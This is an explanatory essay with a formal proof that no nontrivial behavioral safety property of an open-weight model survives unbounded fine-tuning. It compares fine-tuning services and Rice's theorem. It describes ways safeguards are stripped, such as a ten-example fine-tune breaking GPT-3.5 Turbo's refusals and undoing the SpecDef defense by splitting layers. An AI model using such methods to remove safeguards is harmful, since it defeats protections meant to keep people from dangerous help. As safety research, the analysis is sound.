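# Why no nontrivial behavioral safety property survives unbounded fine-tuning

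## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Developers of large AI models usually train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon. Some developers then publish their models' weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy can train the model further, which can remove the refusals. A short mathematical argument shows that if people can change the weights in any way they like, the only behavior certain to survive is behavior common to every model of the same design, safe or dangerous. A guarantee that holds after any change to the weights therefore gives no information about the particular model the developer released.

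The argument concerns whether fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) can remove a safeguard, not how much work that takes. It applies equally to a safeguard that someone can remove in an afternoon and to one whose removal takes as much computing power as building the model did. Most research on the subject is about that difference in effort. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, state the claim informally: enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. They conclude that a practical defense can at best make harmful fine-tuning onerous. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, leave out of their threat model anyone with the budget to train a model from scratch. That is sensible for studying defenses, but it excludes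 the kind of adversary that the impossibility claim is about.

### Why a guarantee should outlast changes

People modify published models all the time. Hugging Face (2026), the leading site for sharing models, passed 2 million public models in 2025, many of them descended from a few families. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba's own figure, which Fortune (2026) reported in August, is above 300,000. Some derivatives are only compressed copies, not retrained models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models and found many generations of descendants.

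A safety test on the original model covers none of these descendants. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) explains that retesting each one is often impractical because it costs too much, takes too long or needs data that is no longer available. The original developer cannot step in either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that an open release cannot be reversed and that the developer can no longer see what people do with the copies. It adds that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can unintentionally erode a model's safety training.

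A developer would like one certificate that covers the released model and everything people later make from it. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) supports this by arguing that a model is fundamentally unsafe if its safeguards are easy to remove, however safe it is in use. That goes too far for ordinary users, since many run the model exactly as they downloaded it and its refusals work as intended. But the argument seems right about deliberate misuse, because the attacker chooses which version to run, and a guarantee that lapses at the first change gives little assurance about that version.

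### Weights, functions and one step of training

A neural network takes an input, performs a long chain of arithmetic on it and produces an output. The architecture is the layout of that arithmetic: which quantities the network adds and multiplies, and in what order. The weights are the numbers that the arithmetic uses, and a large language model has billions of them. Write them all together as $\theta$. The architecture and $\theta$ jointly determine an output for every possible input, and $f_\theta$ stands for the resulting function. (A chatbot picks its words partly at random. In that case $f_\theta$ gives the probability of each possible next word, and those probabilities are still a fixed function of the text so far.)

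Training changes $\theta$. It needs a dataset $D$ of inputs with the outputs that the trainer wants, and a loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta; D)$, a number that is large when the network's outputs are far from the wanted ones. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ is the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; D)$$

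Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to new data, starting from a trained network's weights instead of random ones, and usually runs for many steps.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest possible example, a model with a single weight, $f_\theta(x) = \theta$, which outputs that weight whatever the input. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$ for a target output $y$, the gradient is $\theta - y$. If the weight starts at $\theta = 0$, the target is $y = 1$ and the step size is $\alpha = 0.1$, the first step moves the weight to 0.1, the second moves it to 0.19, and further steps bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

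### Behavioral properties and other properties

A behavioral property depends only on which outputs a model gives to which inputs, so two models that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. The property therefore corresponds to a set $P$ of functions, and a model has the property when the function it computes, $f_\theta$, is in $P$.

Take as the running example "never gives a working answer to any query on this list", where the list contains requests for dangerous instructions. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, define alignment in just this form. They fix a set $\mathcal{O}$ of undesirable input–output pairs, such as a question about making a bomb together with any answer that would actually help, and count a model as aligned when

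$$f_\theta(x) \neq y \quad \text{for all } (x, y) \in \mathcal{O}.$$

Graded requirements fit the definition too. "Makes mistakes on at most 1% of a given distribution of inputs" is also a set of functions.

Many useful facts about a model are not behavioral in this sense. Some are about its training history, such as whether the developer removed virology papers from the training data. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues study a measure of how much a model's weights reveal about the data behind them, and they stress that it is a property of the whole process of sampling data and training, not of any one setting of the weights. Guarantees about the process can hold up differently under later changes. For example, differential privacy, which limits how much training can depend on any one person's data, survives all of them.

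Other properties concern the weights themselves. For example, suppose a network with two weights computes $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$. The settings $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and $w_1 = 10,\ w_2 = 0.1$ both give $f(x) = x$, so no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart. But if both networks take one gradient step of size 0.1 on half the squared error, using a training example with input 1 and target output 2, the first then outputs 1.21 for input 1 and the second outputs about 11.

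The move from one setting to the other is a function-preserving reparameterization, a change of weights that keeps every output the same but can change how the network responds to further training. Bakman and colleagues use the same technique with matrices instead of single numbers, and prove that a model can pass every possible test of its outputs and still produce a forbidden answer after one gradient step on harmless data.

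Two models that behave identically can differ in whether they still refuse after one more training step on a given dataset. They can also differ in recovery time, the number of training steps that a specified attack needs to bring a model to a chosen level of unwanted behavior. Neither is therefore a behavioral property. The claim below is only about behavioral properties, so it does not cover a developer's promise that a model will be slow to retrain.

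### The claim

A function is reachable if an adversary can make the network compute it through an allowed change. A property is closed under a class of updates if every model that has the property still has it after any update in the class.

Closure is easy to get when the class of updates is small. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write an update as $\theta' = \theta + u$ and look for update rules that keep a model within a set error limit whatever dataset it is trained on, even one chosen to do damage. Their method computes a region of weight space around $\theta$ in which every setting provably meets the limit, and it pulls any proposed update back into that region. Every property is closed under a rule that never changes the weights, and they note that this degenerate rule satisfies the definition perfectly.

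The unbounded adversary is the opposite extreme, someone who holds the weights and has no limit on data, compute, number of training steps or kind of change. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* defines "strong resistance" as staying below a threshold of harmfulness through an unlimited number of training steps, and "weak resistance" as doing so for at least a certain number. Even strong resistance assumes that the attacker trains on harmful examples in the ordinary way. The unbounded adversary can also overwrite the weights directly, so the claim by itself does not rule out strong resistance.

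A behavioral property is trivial if every function the architecture can compute has it, or if none does. In the one-weight model, "gives the same output to every input" is trivial because no value of $\theta$ makes it false. "Never outputs a number above 5" is nontrivial because it is true at $\theta = 0$ and false at $\theta = 6$.

In one plain sentence, the claim is that a behavioral property which survives every change an unbounded adversary can make is trivial. Formally, let $\Theta$ be the set of all settings of the weights and $\mathcal{F} = \{f_\theta : \theta \in \Theta\}$ the set of functions the architecture can compute. Then for any set $P$ of functions,

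$$\big(f_\theta \in P \Rightarrow f_{\theta'} \in P \ \text{ for all } \theta, \theta' \in \Theta\big) \ \Longrightarrow\ P \cap \mathcal{F} = \mathcal{F} \ \text{ or } \ P \cap \mathcal{F} = \varnothing.$$

The condition on the left is that the property is closed under every possible update, meaning that no update can remove it. On the right, the empty case, where no model has the property, is useless to a developer because the released model would lack it too. The only other case is a property that every model of that architecture has.

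If any setting of the weights produces a working answer to any query on the list of dangerous queries, then "never gives a working answer" is a nontrivial property, and some change to the weights destroys it. Whether such a setting exists is a separate question about what the architecture can compute. The claim is also only that *some* change destroys the property. The refusals may well survive when a company fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service records.

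### Holding the weights and sending in data

Some people who fine-tune a model have a copy of its weights, because the developer published them or somebody stole them. Others can only submit data to the provider's fine-tuning service.

A person with a copy of the model can use any training method, edit individual weights, alter the architecture and switch off any filter that came with it. Nobody can take the copy back. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. OpenAI kept GPT-4o on its own servers, so when an April 2025 update made the model excessively flattering, the company went back to the previous version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published and which people download more than 3 million times a month.

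The customer of a fine-tuning service has far less freedom. According to Microsoft's guide to its Foundry platform, the customer chooses a base model, a training method, the data and a few settings, such as the number of passes through the data. Microsoft then trains the model on its own machines using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a small set of numbers instead of all the weights. Microsoft specifies that customers cannot download the fine-tuned versions of some models it hosts. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for models of the GPT-4 generation, also describes a scan of the training data that can stop the job before it starts and a test of the finished model that can block its deployment.

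The deployment test is a simple example of nontrivial closure. Every fine-tuned model that reaches a customer has passed it, because Microsoft withholds any that fail. This does not contradict the claim, since the customer is far from an unbounded adversary.

Passing a provider's test is still a much weaker condition than being safe. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI judges that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. It cites an experiment in which fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples through the public service, for less than 20 cents, broke the model's safeguards. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it, and its remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

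Some services fall in between. Thinking Machines runs a service called Tinker that fine-tunes open-weight models on its own hardware, also with LoRA, and lets customers download the trained weights. Customers control only what the service exposes during training, but once they download the weights, they can do anything to them.

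## The proof, and which limits on the adversary block it

The proof takes four lines. Suppose a developer releases a model with weights $\theta$ and a behavioral property $P$ that no change to the weights can remove.

1. Pick any function $g$ that the architecture can compute.
2. Some setting of the weights computes it. Call that setting $\theta'$, so that $g = f_{\theta'}$.
3. Let $\delta = \theta' - \theta$, the list of differences between the two settings, weight by weight. An unbounded adversary can add any list of numbers to the weights, including $\delta$, and this turns $\theta$ into $\theta + \delta = \theta'$.
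4. Since $P$ survives every change, $f_{\theta+\delta}$ has $P$. But $f_{\theta+\delta}$ is $g$, so $g$ has $P$.

The choice of $g$ was free, so every function in $\mathcal{F}$ has $P$, which makes $P$ trivial.

The argument starts from a single released model, so a developer can't avoid it by promising safety only for that model rather than for all safe models. Rounding doesn't block the argument either. Computers store weights with limited precision, often 16 bits each, so the number of possible settings is very large but finite, and the adversary can still replace one setting with another.

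The proof gives no method for finding $\theta'$. It guarantees only that such weights exist.

### What the proof assumes

The property must depend on the function alone, so it makes no difference which of the many weight settings that compute $g$ the adversary ends up with. The same four-line argument also works for properties of the weights themselves, such as "a given attack needs at least 1,000 steps to retrain this model", because some way of overwriting the weights destroys that property too. The argument does not apply to facts about the past, such as what the developer left out of the training data.

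The proof also requires that the adversary be able to set every weight freely. Customers of a fine-tuning service can't do this, and most of what follows is about how far we can weaken the assumption before the conclusion fails.

Finally, $P$ has to survive in every case, not just in most cases. The difference is large in real models. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. They established with 99% confidence that, at the noise level they tested, more than 90% of random directions leave its score on a safety benchmark intact. Then they searched for the worst direction and found that a short move along it ruined all the model's abilities. A guarantee that the refusals survive random noise would be nontrivial and, for this model, mostly true, but it would give no protection against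 somebody who chooses the direction.

### The smallest example

A threshold unit is about the simplest network there is. It takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and has three weights: $w_1$, $w_2$ and a bias $b$, which is a number added whatever the input. It outputs 1 if

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b > 0$$

and 0 otherwise. There are four possible inputs and two possible outputs for each, so there are $2^4 = 16$ Boolean functions of two inputs. The unit can compute 14 of them.

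XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, is one of the two functions it cannot compute. Computing XOR would require $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. It would also require $b \le 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$, a contradiction. The other function is the opposite of XOR, which is 1 when the inputs are equal. The same argument with the inequalities reversed rules it out.

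Now let the "safe" behavior be "outputs 0 on (1,1)". Seven of the 14 functions have this property. For each, the table gives weights that compute it and the bias above which the unit outputs 1 on (1,1).

| Function | $w_1, w_2$ | $b$ | Property lost when $b$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0, 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| neither input is 1 | −1, −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| $x_1$ and not $x_2$ | 1, −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
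| $x_2$ and not $x_1$ | −1, 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| not $x_1$ | −1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| not $x_2$ | 0, −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| not both inputs are 1 | −1, −1 | 1.5 | 2 |

In every row, changing one number is enough. This holds for any other weights, because raising $b$ above $-(w_1 + w_2)$ makes the sum on (1,1) positive.

No change to the three weights can remove the property "is not XOR", because the unit cannot compute XOR with any weights. The property therefore passes the strictest possible test of durability, but someone who learns that a particular unit has it learns nothing about that unit.

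Changing a bias is a good model of what fine-tuning does to large networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained adapters that add one fixed list of numbers to each layer's output, the same for every input. Across 18 language models and 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, these adapters reached an average accuracy of 0.746, compared with 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the unmodified models. On one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adapter has about 40,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA. They did not test removing safeguards, but their result suggests that models could already do much of what fine-tuning appears to teach them.

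### Which properties are closed under restricted updates

Suppose the adversary may use only some updates. A function $h$ is then reachable from $g$ if a chain of allowed updates leads from $g$ to $h$, where each update may start from any weights that compute the current function. A property is closed exactly when no such chain leads from a function that has the property to one that lacks it.

The smallest closed property that contains $g$ is therefore "is reachable from $g$", and every closed property is a union of such sets. So a nontrivial closed property exists if and only if some function $h$ in $\mathcal{F}$ is not reachable from some other function $g$ in $\mathcal{F}$. In that case, "is reachable from $g$" is closed, true of $g$ and false of $h$. The unbounded adversary can get from any function to any other in a single update, so only trivial properties are closed under its updates.

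For example, suppose that users of the threshold unit can lower its bias but cannot raise it or change $w_1$ or $w_2$. Lowering the bias can change an output from 1 to 0 but never from 0 to 1. "Outputs 0 on (1,1)" is therefore closed, and it is nontrivial because seven functions have it and seven don't. "Outputs 1 on (1,1)" is not closed, since a low enough bias changes that output to 0.

A link may start from any weights that compute the current function. A behavioral property cannot separate two models with the same outputs, so a closed one must survive allowed updates from the most fragile of those models as well as from the sturdiest. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove the equivalent for promises about speed. Suppose a developer guarantees a minimum number of attack steps, based only on quantities that function-preserving reparameterization leaves unchanged. That number cannot exceed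 the number of steps needed for the fastest-recovering version of the model. A developer who wants to promise more has to look at the weights, since tests of the outputs cannot support a higher number.

### Why limiting each step is not enough

A natural restriction is to allow only small changes. Say that each update may move the weights by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, meaning that $\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon$, where $\lVert \delta \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose that $P$ is closed under every such update. To get from $\theta$ to any other setting $\theta'$, divide the straight line between them into

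$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

equal steps. None is longer than $\varepsilon$, so each one preserves $P$, and the model at $\theta'$ has $P$ as well. Since $\theta'$ could be any setting, $P$ is trivial again, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

The last unit in the table has $w_1 = w_2 = -1$ and $b = 1.5$. If each update can raise the bias by at most 0.1, five updates of that size bring it to 2.0, and the unit still gives its original output on all four inputs. A sixth brings the bias to 2.1 and changes the output on (1,1) to 1. Comparing outputs after each update would therefore show no change until the property was already lost.

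Some defenses in effect force small steps. One example is SpecDef, by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, which rescales parts of a network without changing its outputs, so that training at the usual step size breaks down. This slows an attack, but the attacker can still reach every function. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also prove that an attacker can undo the rescaling by making the network larger. Splitting each layer into $k$ layers reduces the largest scaling factor to its $k$-th root, so a factor of 10,000 falls to 10 with four times as many layers.

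An exception to the argument against per-step limits is a limit that shrinks as the weights approach the edge of the safe region. If each update may cover at most half of the remaining distance to $b = 2.0$, the bias can go from 1.5 to 1.75, then 1.875, but it never passes 2.0. The steps add up to less than 0.5, so the rule also limits the total change. To enforce it, someone must know where the edge is and be able to refuse an update. The safe regions that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute take a similar approach, and they suit a provider that keeps the weights on its own machines.

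### What a limit on the total buys

If the limit is on the total distance from the released weights, nontrivial guarantees are possible. The best-understood kind comes from adding random noise to the weights and averaging the model's score over many draws. After a small change to the weights, the new distribution of noisy models still mostly overlaps the old one, so the average score cannot change much.

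Chen and colleagues apply this to fine-tuning. Let $p$ be the released model's average safety score under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each weight, and let $d$ be the total distance that later training moves the weights. Then the noisy fine-tuned model scores at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number is below $z$. The bound holds for any fine-tuning data, including data that an attacker has chosen.

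Qwen2.5-7B scored $p \ge 0.9$ at $\sigma = 0.003$. Suppose that several people modify the model in turn, and each moves the weights 0.0015 further in the same direction. Each person then starts with a weaker guarantee than the person before. The guaranteed score falls from 0.90 to 0.78 after the first modification, 0.61 after the second, 0.41 after the third and 0.24 after the fourth.

The allowance is also tiny. The guaranteed score falls to one half at a distance of about 0.004. The random noise, spread over 7 billion weights, has a length of around 250, and the model still scores 0.9 with that noise added. The bound is so much smaller than the noise because it must hold even in the worst direction.

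An experiment on image classifiers shows how quickly ordinary training can move a model's weights past such a limit. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) wanted to help owners prove that somebody had stolen their model. They trained a network to give agreed wrong labels to a secret set of images, which is a nontrivial behavioral property, and used noise to certify it. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the certificate guarantees that the network still gives at least 93% of the secret labels if the weights move a distance of up to 0.8, 51% at a distance of 1, and 5% at 1.2. One pass of fine-tuning through the training data, at the lowest learning rate they tried, moved the weights 2.85, so the guarantee at distance 1 stopped applying about a third of the way through that pass.

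The watermark lasted much longer than the guarantee. Bansal and colleagues checked it with noise added and found all the secret labels intact after 50 passes of that fine-tuning. But another attack, which trained the network to imitate its own earlier outputs with a penalty on its weights, erased them completely. The fine-tuning result gives some reason to think that bounds of this kind are pessimistic about ordinary training, but the successful attack is a reason not to rely on the record of failed attacks instead of the bound.

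Nobody can make a person who has downloaded a model stop at a distance of 1. A limit on distance is useful against that person only if it follows from a limit on something else, such as their training steps, compute or data.

### A limit on steps

An adversary limited to one step of any size can still reach $\theta'$ by adding $\theta' - \theta$ to the parameters. Requiring gradient descent doesn't prevent this if the adversary chooses the loss. The loss $\frac{1}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert^2$ has gradient $\theta - \theta'$, so one step with learning rate 1 lands exactly on $\theta'$.

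That trick requires already knowing $\theta'$, but one step can be enough even without that knowledge. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues construct a model $f_a(x) = ax$, where $x$ is $-1$ or $1$ and the forbidden skill is to output $x$ itself. The developer releases it with $a = 0$, so it outputs 0 for every input, which gives no information about the right answer. One ordinary gradient step of size 1 on a single example gives $a = 1$, and the model then performs the skill perfectly. A limit on the number of steps therefore needs a limit on their size too. Since $n$ steps of length at most $\varepsilon$ cover a distance of at most $n\varepsilon$, the two limits together bound the total distance.

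### A limit on data

An adversary with unlimited compute and no training data can try weight settings one after another if it has a test for success. For the threshold unit, three values for each of $w_1$ and $w_2$ (−1, 0 and 1) and four for the bias (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5) give 36 settings, which together compute all 14 functions. The adversary tests each setting by its output on (1,1), and 18 of the 36 pass. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has $2^{112{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ settings, a number with about 34 billion digits. The list is finite, so the adversary in the proof can search all of it, although nobody will ever complete the search in practice.

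A search that starts from a trained model can be far shorter. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) randomly changed the weights of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, scored each version on examples of a task and combined the answers of the best 50. With the same training compute and no gradients, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement-learning methods in mathematics, coding, writing and chemistry, although part of the gain came from better-formatted answers. They found that good settings are so rare in untrained networks that random guessing is hopeless.

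The tasks in *Neural Thickets* were harmless, and the method still needs scored examples. But the paper shows that starting from a released model's weights can make the search far smaller, so counting all possible settings greatly overstates the protection that missing data gives.

Missing data matters most when the model must learn an arbitrary rule. Gröger and colleagues included two tasks of this kind, a letter cipher and a lookup table of words. Earlier training doesn't determine which letter or word is right, so the model can learn the rule only from the new data.

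Suppose a developer keeps secret a table of 20 code words, each with 1,000 possible meanings. An adversary who can check one meaning at a time needs at most 20,000 tries. An adversary who can only check the whole table has $10^{60}$ tables to try, which is infeasible in practice but possible with unlimited compute. With no test at all, even unlimited compute does not help. The right weights exist, as the proof requires, and the adversary may have produced them, but the adversary cannot tell them from the wrong ones.

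So withholding data protects a model against unlimited compute only if the adversary can neither obtain the data elsewhere nor recognize success. Both conditions are hard to meet. Anyone can see whether a model has refused a request, so withholding data cannot protect refusals. Checking whether a set of laboratory instructions would work is much harder, so withheld knowledge could be a barrier there. On obtaining data elsewhere, *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) cites Kaunismaa and colleagues for the point that the outputs of safeguarded models may serve as training material for drawing out harmful capabilities.

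Some nontrivial guarantees hold only while the adversary lacks certain knowledge. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) describes a watermark that consists of small secret changes to the biases in a model's last layer, which make certain words slightly more likely. The proof assumes that the adversary is uncertain what an ideal unmarked model looks like, and it shows that such an adversary can't make the mark undetectable while keeping the model's quality high. The paper acknowledges that no watermark can withstand someone who knows enough to train an unmarked model.

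### A limit on compute

Limited compute can make $\theta'$ hard to find, but once one person has found and published it, everyone else needs only enough compute to download a file. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A guarantee based on limited compute therefore has to hold against the best-funded person who might share the result, or assume that nobody shares it.

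### Could such an adversary build its own model?

One possible objection is that this adversary has no use for the released model. Someone with unlimited data and compute could train a dangerous model from scratch, regardless of the safeguards in anyone else's weights.

No nontrivial behavioral safety property survives unbounded fine-tuning, and researchers who build defenses acknowledge this in their assumptions. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) consider only attackers with limited compute, for example enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. Like Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, they exclude attackers willing to spend a significant fraction of the original training cost.

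The proof still holds if we grant the objection, but we should draw a different conclusion from it. Every safeguard, however good, fails against an unbounded adversary, so the proof is a poor reason to dismiss a particular one. It does rule out any guarantee that sets no limit on the adversary's budget. For example, the guarantee "This model will not help build a weapon, whatever anyone does to it" is false if the architecture can compute a function that helps. It may still be true that removing the safeguard takes at least a certain amount of resources, and it is useful to compare that amount with what the adversary would need without the released model.

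Most of the people who matter for this comparison can afford to modify a model but not to build one. The proof contains no numbers that a developer could use to work out how many of them a safeguard stops.

### Requiring the modified model to stay capable

Another way to restore the guarantee is to count only modifications that leave the model useful, since an attacker who removes a model's refusals by making it generate random text gains little. Any definition of tamper resistance must also require the developer to keep the model useful. Otherwise, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, a developer could get very strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, which would make the model worthless.

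The proof changes little if the adversary must end with a capable model. Let $C$ be the set of functions that count as capable. If $P$ survives every change that ends in a capable model, then every function in both $\mathcal{F}$ and $C$ has $P$. The requirement therefore helps only if every capable function that the architecture can compute is also safe.

For most safeguards in use, the developer has already produced weights that make the same architecture capable and unsafe, because developers usually add refusals by fine-tuning a capable model that lacks them. Further fine-tuning can quickly return the model to a similar state. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples for only ten steps, its safety score collapsed while its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact.

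The threshold unit gives an example of an exception. The unit is "capable" if it keeps its original outputs on the three inputs other than (1,1). For six of the seven safe functions in the table, some weights preserve those outputs and give 1 on (1,1). The exception is "neither input is 1". Keeping its three outputs requires $b > 0$, $w_1 + b \le 0$ and $w_2 + b \le 0$, so $w_1 + w_2 + b$ is at most $-b$, which is negative. A unit that starts with this function therefore cannot become unsafe while staying capable, because it would have to compute one of the two functions that a threshold unit cannot compute.

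A language model with this feature would have a useful skill that it could exercise only while being safe. In the known cases, however, useful skills tend to be linked to dangerous ones. Casper and colleagues give the example of cybersecurity, where the ability to defend a system is closely tied to the ability to attack one.

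## How far the argument resembles Rice's theorem

Like the claim about fine-tuning, Rice's theorem divides behavioral properties into trivial and nontrivial ones. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published the theorem, which is about computer programs, in 1953, and several recent papers use it to argue that nobody can verify AI alignment. The two results use similar definitions, but one can apply to a model when the other does not.

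### Rice's theorem and its proof

A program takes an input and either produces an output eventually or runs forever. It therefore computes a partial function, one that may be undefined on some inputs. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, number all programs and write $\varphi_m$ for the partial function that program $m$ computes. A property, meaning a set $P$ of programs, is extensional if

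$$\varphi_m = \varphi_n \implies (m \in P \iff n \in P).$$

"Extensional" is the same condition as "behavioral", applied to programs instead of networks. Rice proved that every nontrivial extensional property is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

Rice's theorem follows from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program $a$ ever finishes on a given input $i$. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every $a$ and $i$. If one could, we could write a program $d$ that takes any program's code, uses the algorithm to check whether that program halts on its own code, and then does the opposite. Given its own code, $d$ would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is impossible.

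Suppose some checker could decide, for every program, whether it satisfies the running example, "never gives a working answer to any query on this list".

1. Pick a program $q$ that does give a working answer to a query on the list.
2. For any program $a$ and input $i$, write a new program $t$. Whatever query it receives, $t$ first runs $a$ on $i$ and discards the result. Then it runs $q$ on the query and outputs the answer.
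3. If $a$ halts on $i$, then $t$ computes the same function as $q$ and is unsafe. If $a$ never halts on $i$, then $t$ never outputs anything and is safe.
4. Give the code of $t$ to the checker. The verdict "unsafe" means that $a$ halts on $i$, and "safe" means that it doesn't.

The checker would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. The construction works for any nontrivial extensional property, because a program that never outputs anything either has the property or lacks it, and $q$ can be any program for which the opposite is true.

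### Checking a property and keeping it

Rice's theorem limits what an algorithm can find out about a program, while the fine-tuning argument limits what a developer can preserve when somebody else controls the weights. The fine-tuning argument involves no algorithms and would hold even if checking a property took no effort.

Neither Rice's theorem nor the fine-tuning result implies the other. A single test on the input (1,1) decides whether the threshold unit outputs 0 there, but anyone who can raise the bias can remove that property. Conversely, if users can only rename a program's variables, every behavioral property survives, including all those that Rice proved undecidable, because renaming never changes what a program computes.

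Rice's theorem and the fine-tuning argument also call for different remedies. A developer can get around Rice's theorem by writing a program together with a proof that it is safe, and the proof stays valid for that program. But a proof that $f_\theta$ is safe doesn't show that $f_{\theta+\delta}$ is safe. A fast and perfect checker would improve a fine-tuning service's deployment tests, but it wouldn't stop someone with a copy of the weights from making an unsafe version.

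### Why the properties of a fixed network are decidable

Rice's proof needs a programming language that can express $t$, which must run another program for however long that program takes. A feedforward network, in which data passes once through a fixed series of layers, cannot do this because it performs the same number of operations on every input and always finishes. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that if the inputs have $L$ bits, one can test all $2^L$ of them. This makes the question decidable, but the test is impractical because a language model that reads 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{5000}$ possible inputs of that length.

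Verification tools do better by using the network's structure. In a ReLU network, each unit computes a weighted sum $z$ and outputs $\max(0, z)$, so it is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs $z$. Once we fix which units are on, the network is linear, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input with that pattern breaks a given linear requirement. A network with $k$ units has at most $2^k$ patterns, so we can decide the question by checking each one, even when the inputs are arbitrary real numbers.

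Going through all the patterns can still take far too long. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that several such questions about ReLU networks are co-NP-complete:

- whether the outputs stay within set limits for every input in a region
- whether two networks compute the same function
- whether raising one input can never lower the output
- whether the output is independent of inputs marked as secret

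For problems in this class, anyone can quickly confirm a violation once somebody has found it. But no algorithm can settle every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. (Papers that call network verification NP-complete ask the opposite question, whether a violation exists.)

The hardness proof turns a logic puzzle with $n$ true-or-false variables and $m$ clauses into a network. Each clause requires at least one of three conditions on the variables to hold. Wurm's network has $4n + 2m + 1$ units, and its output for any assignment of true and false is the number of clauses it satisfies. Intermediate inputs such as 0.7 never give a higher output than the assignment they round to. So "the output never exceeds $m-1$" is true exactly when no assignment satisfies every clause. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs only 1,201 units, but it has $2^{100}$ possible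 assignments.

Wurm also studies whether a network is safe for every allowed input and every setting of its weights, when each weight can take any value in its own interval. This question is motivated by hardware faults, but it is much closer to fine-tuning. It is $\forall\mathbb{R}$-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no solution in the real numbers. The problem is still decidable, but it is probably harder than co-NP. Existing verifiers treat the weights as constants and solve linear constraints, whereas here unknown weights multiply unknown activations. Wurm proves that the problem stays this hard even if the intervals shrink as the network grows, at least for networks that use some weights in two places.

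If the intervals include every possible setting, the fine-tuning argument shows without further computation that no nontrivial property is guaranteed. With narrower intervals, a nontrivial guarantee may exist, but verifying it is hard.

### Networks that Rice's theorem does cover

Rice's theorem applies to a kind of network if such networks can compute everything that programs can. Dantsin and Wolpert prove this for idealized recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and keep a memory between steps. Their version has infinitely many registers, each able to hold a number of any size, and it may run forever. They show how to translate any program into such a network and back, so Rice's theorem applies to these networks too. They add that algorithms may still exist for testing restricted classes of recurrent networks.

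The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, is a less clear case. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) proves that an idealized transformer can also compute anything a program can, but leaves finite precision to later work. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studies a simpler kind, in which each attention step selects a single position in the text. An algorithm can decide whether two of these transformers compute the same function, but any such algorithm needs memory exponential in their size in the worst case. The paper also cites a proof that verification is undecidable for transformers with the usual softmax attention if their precision is finite but unbounded.

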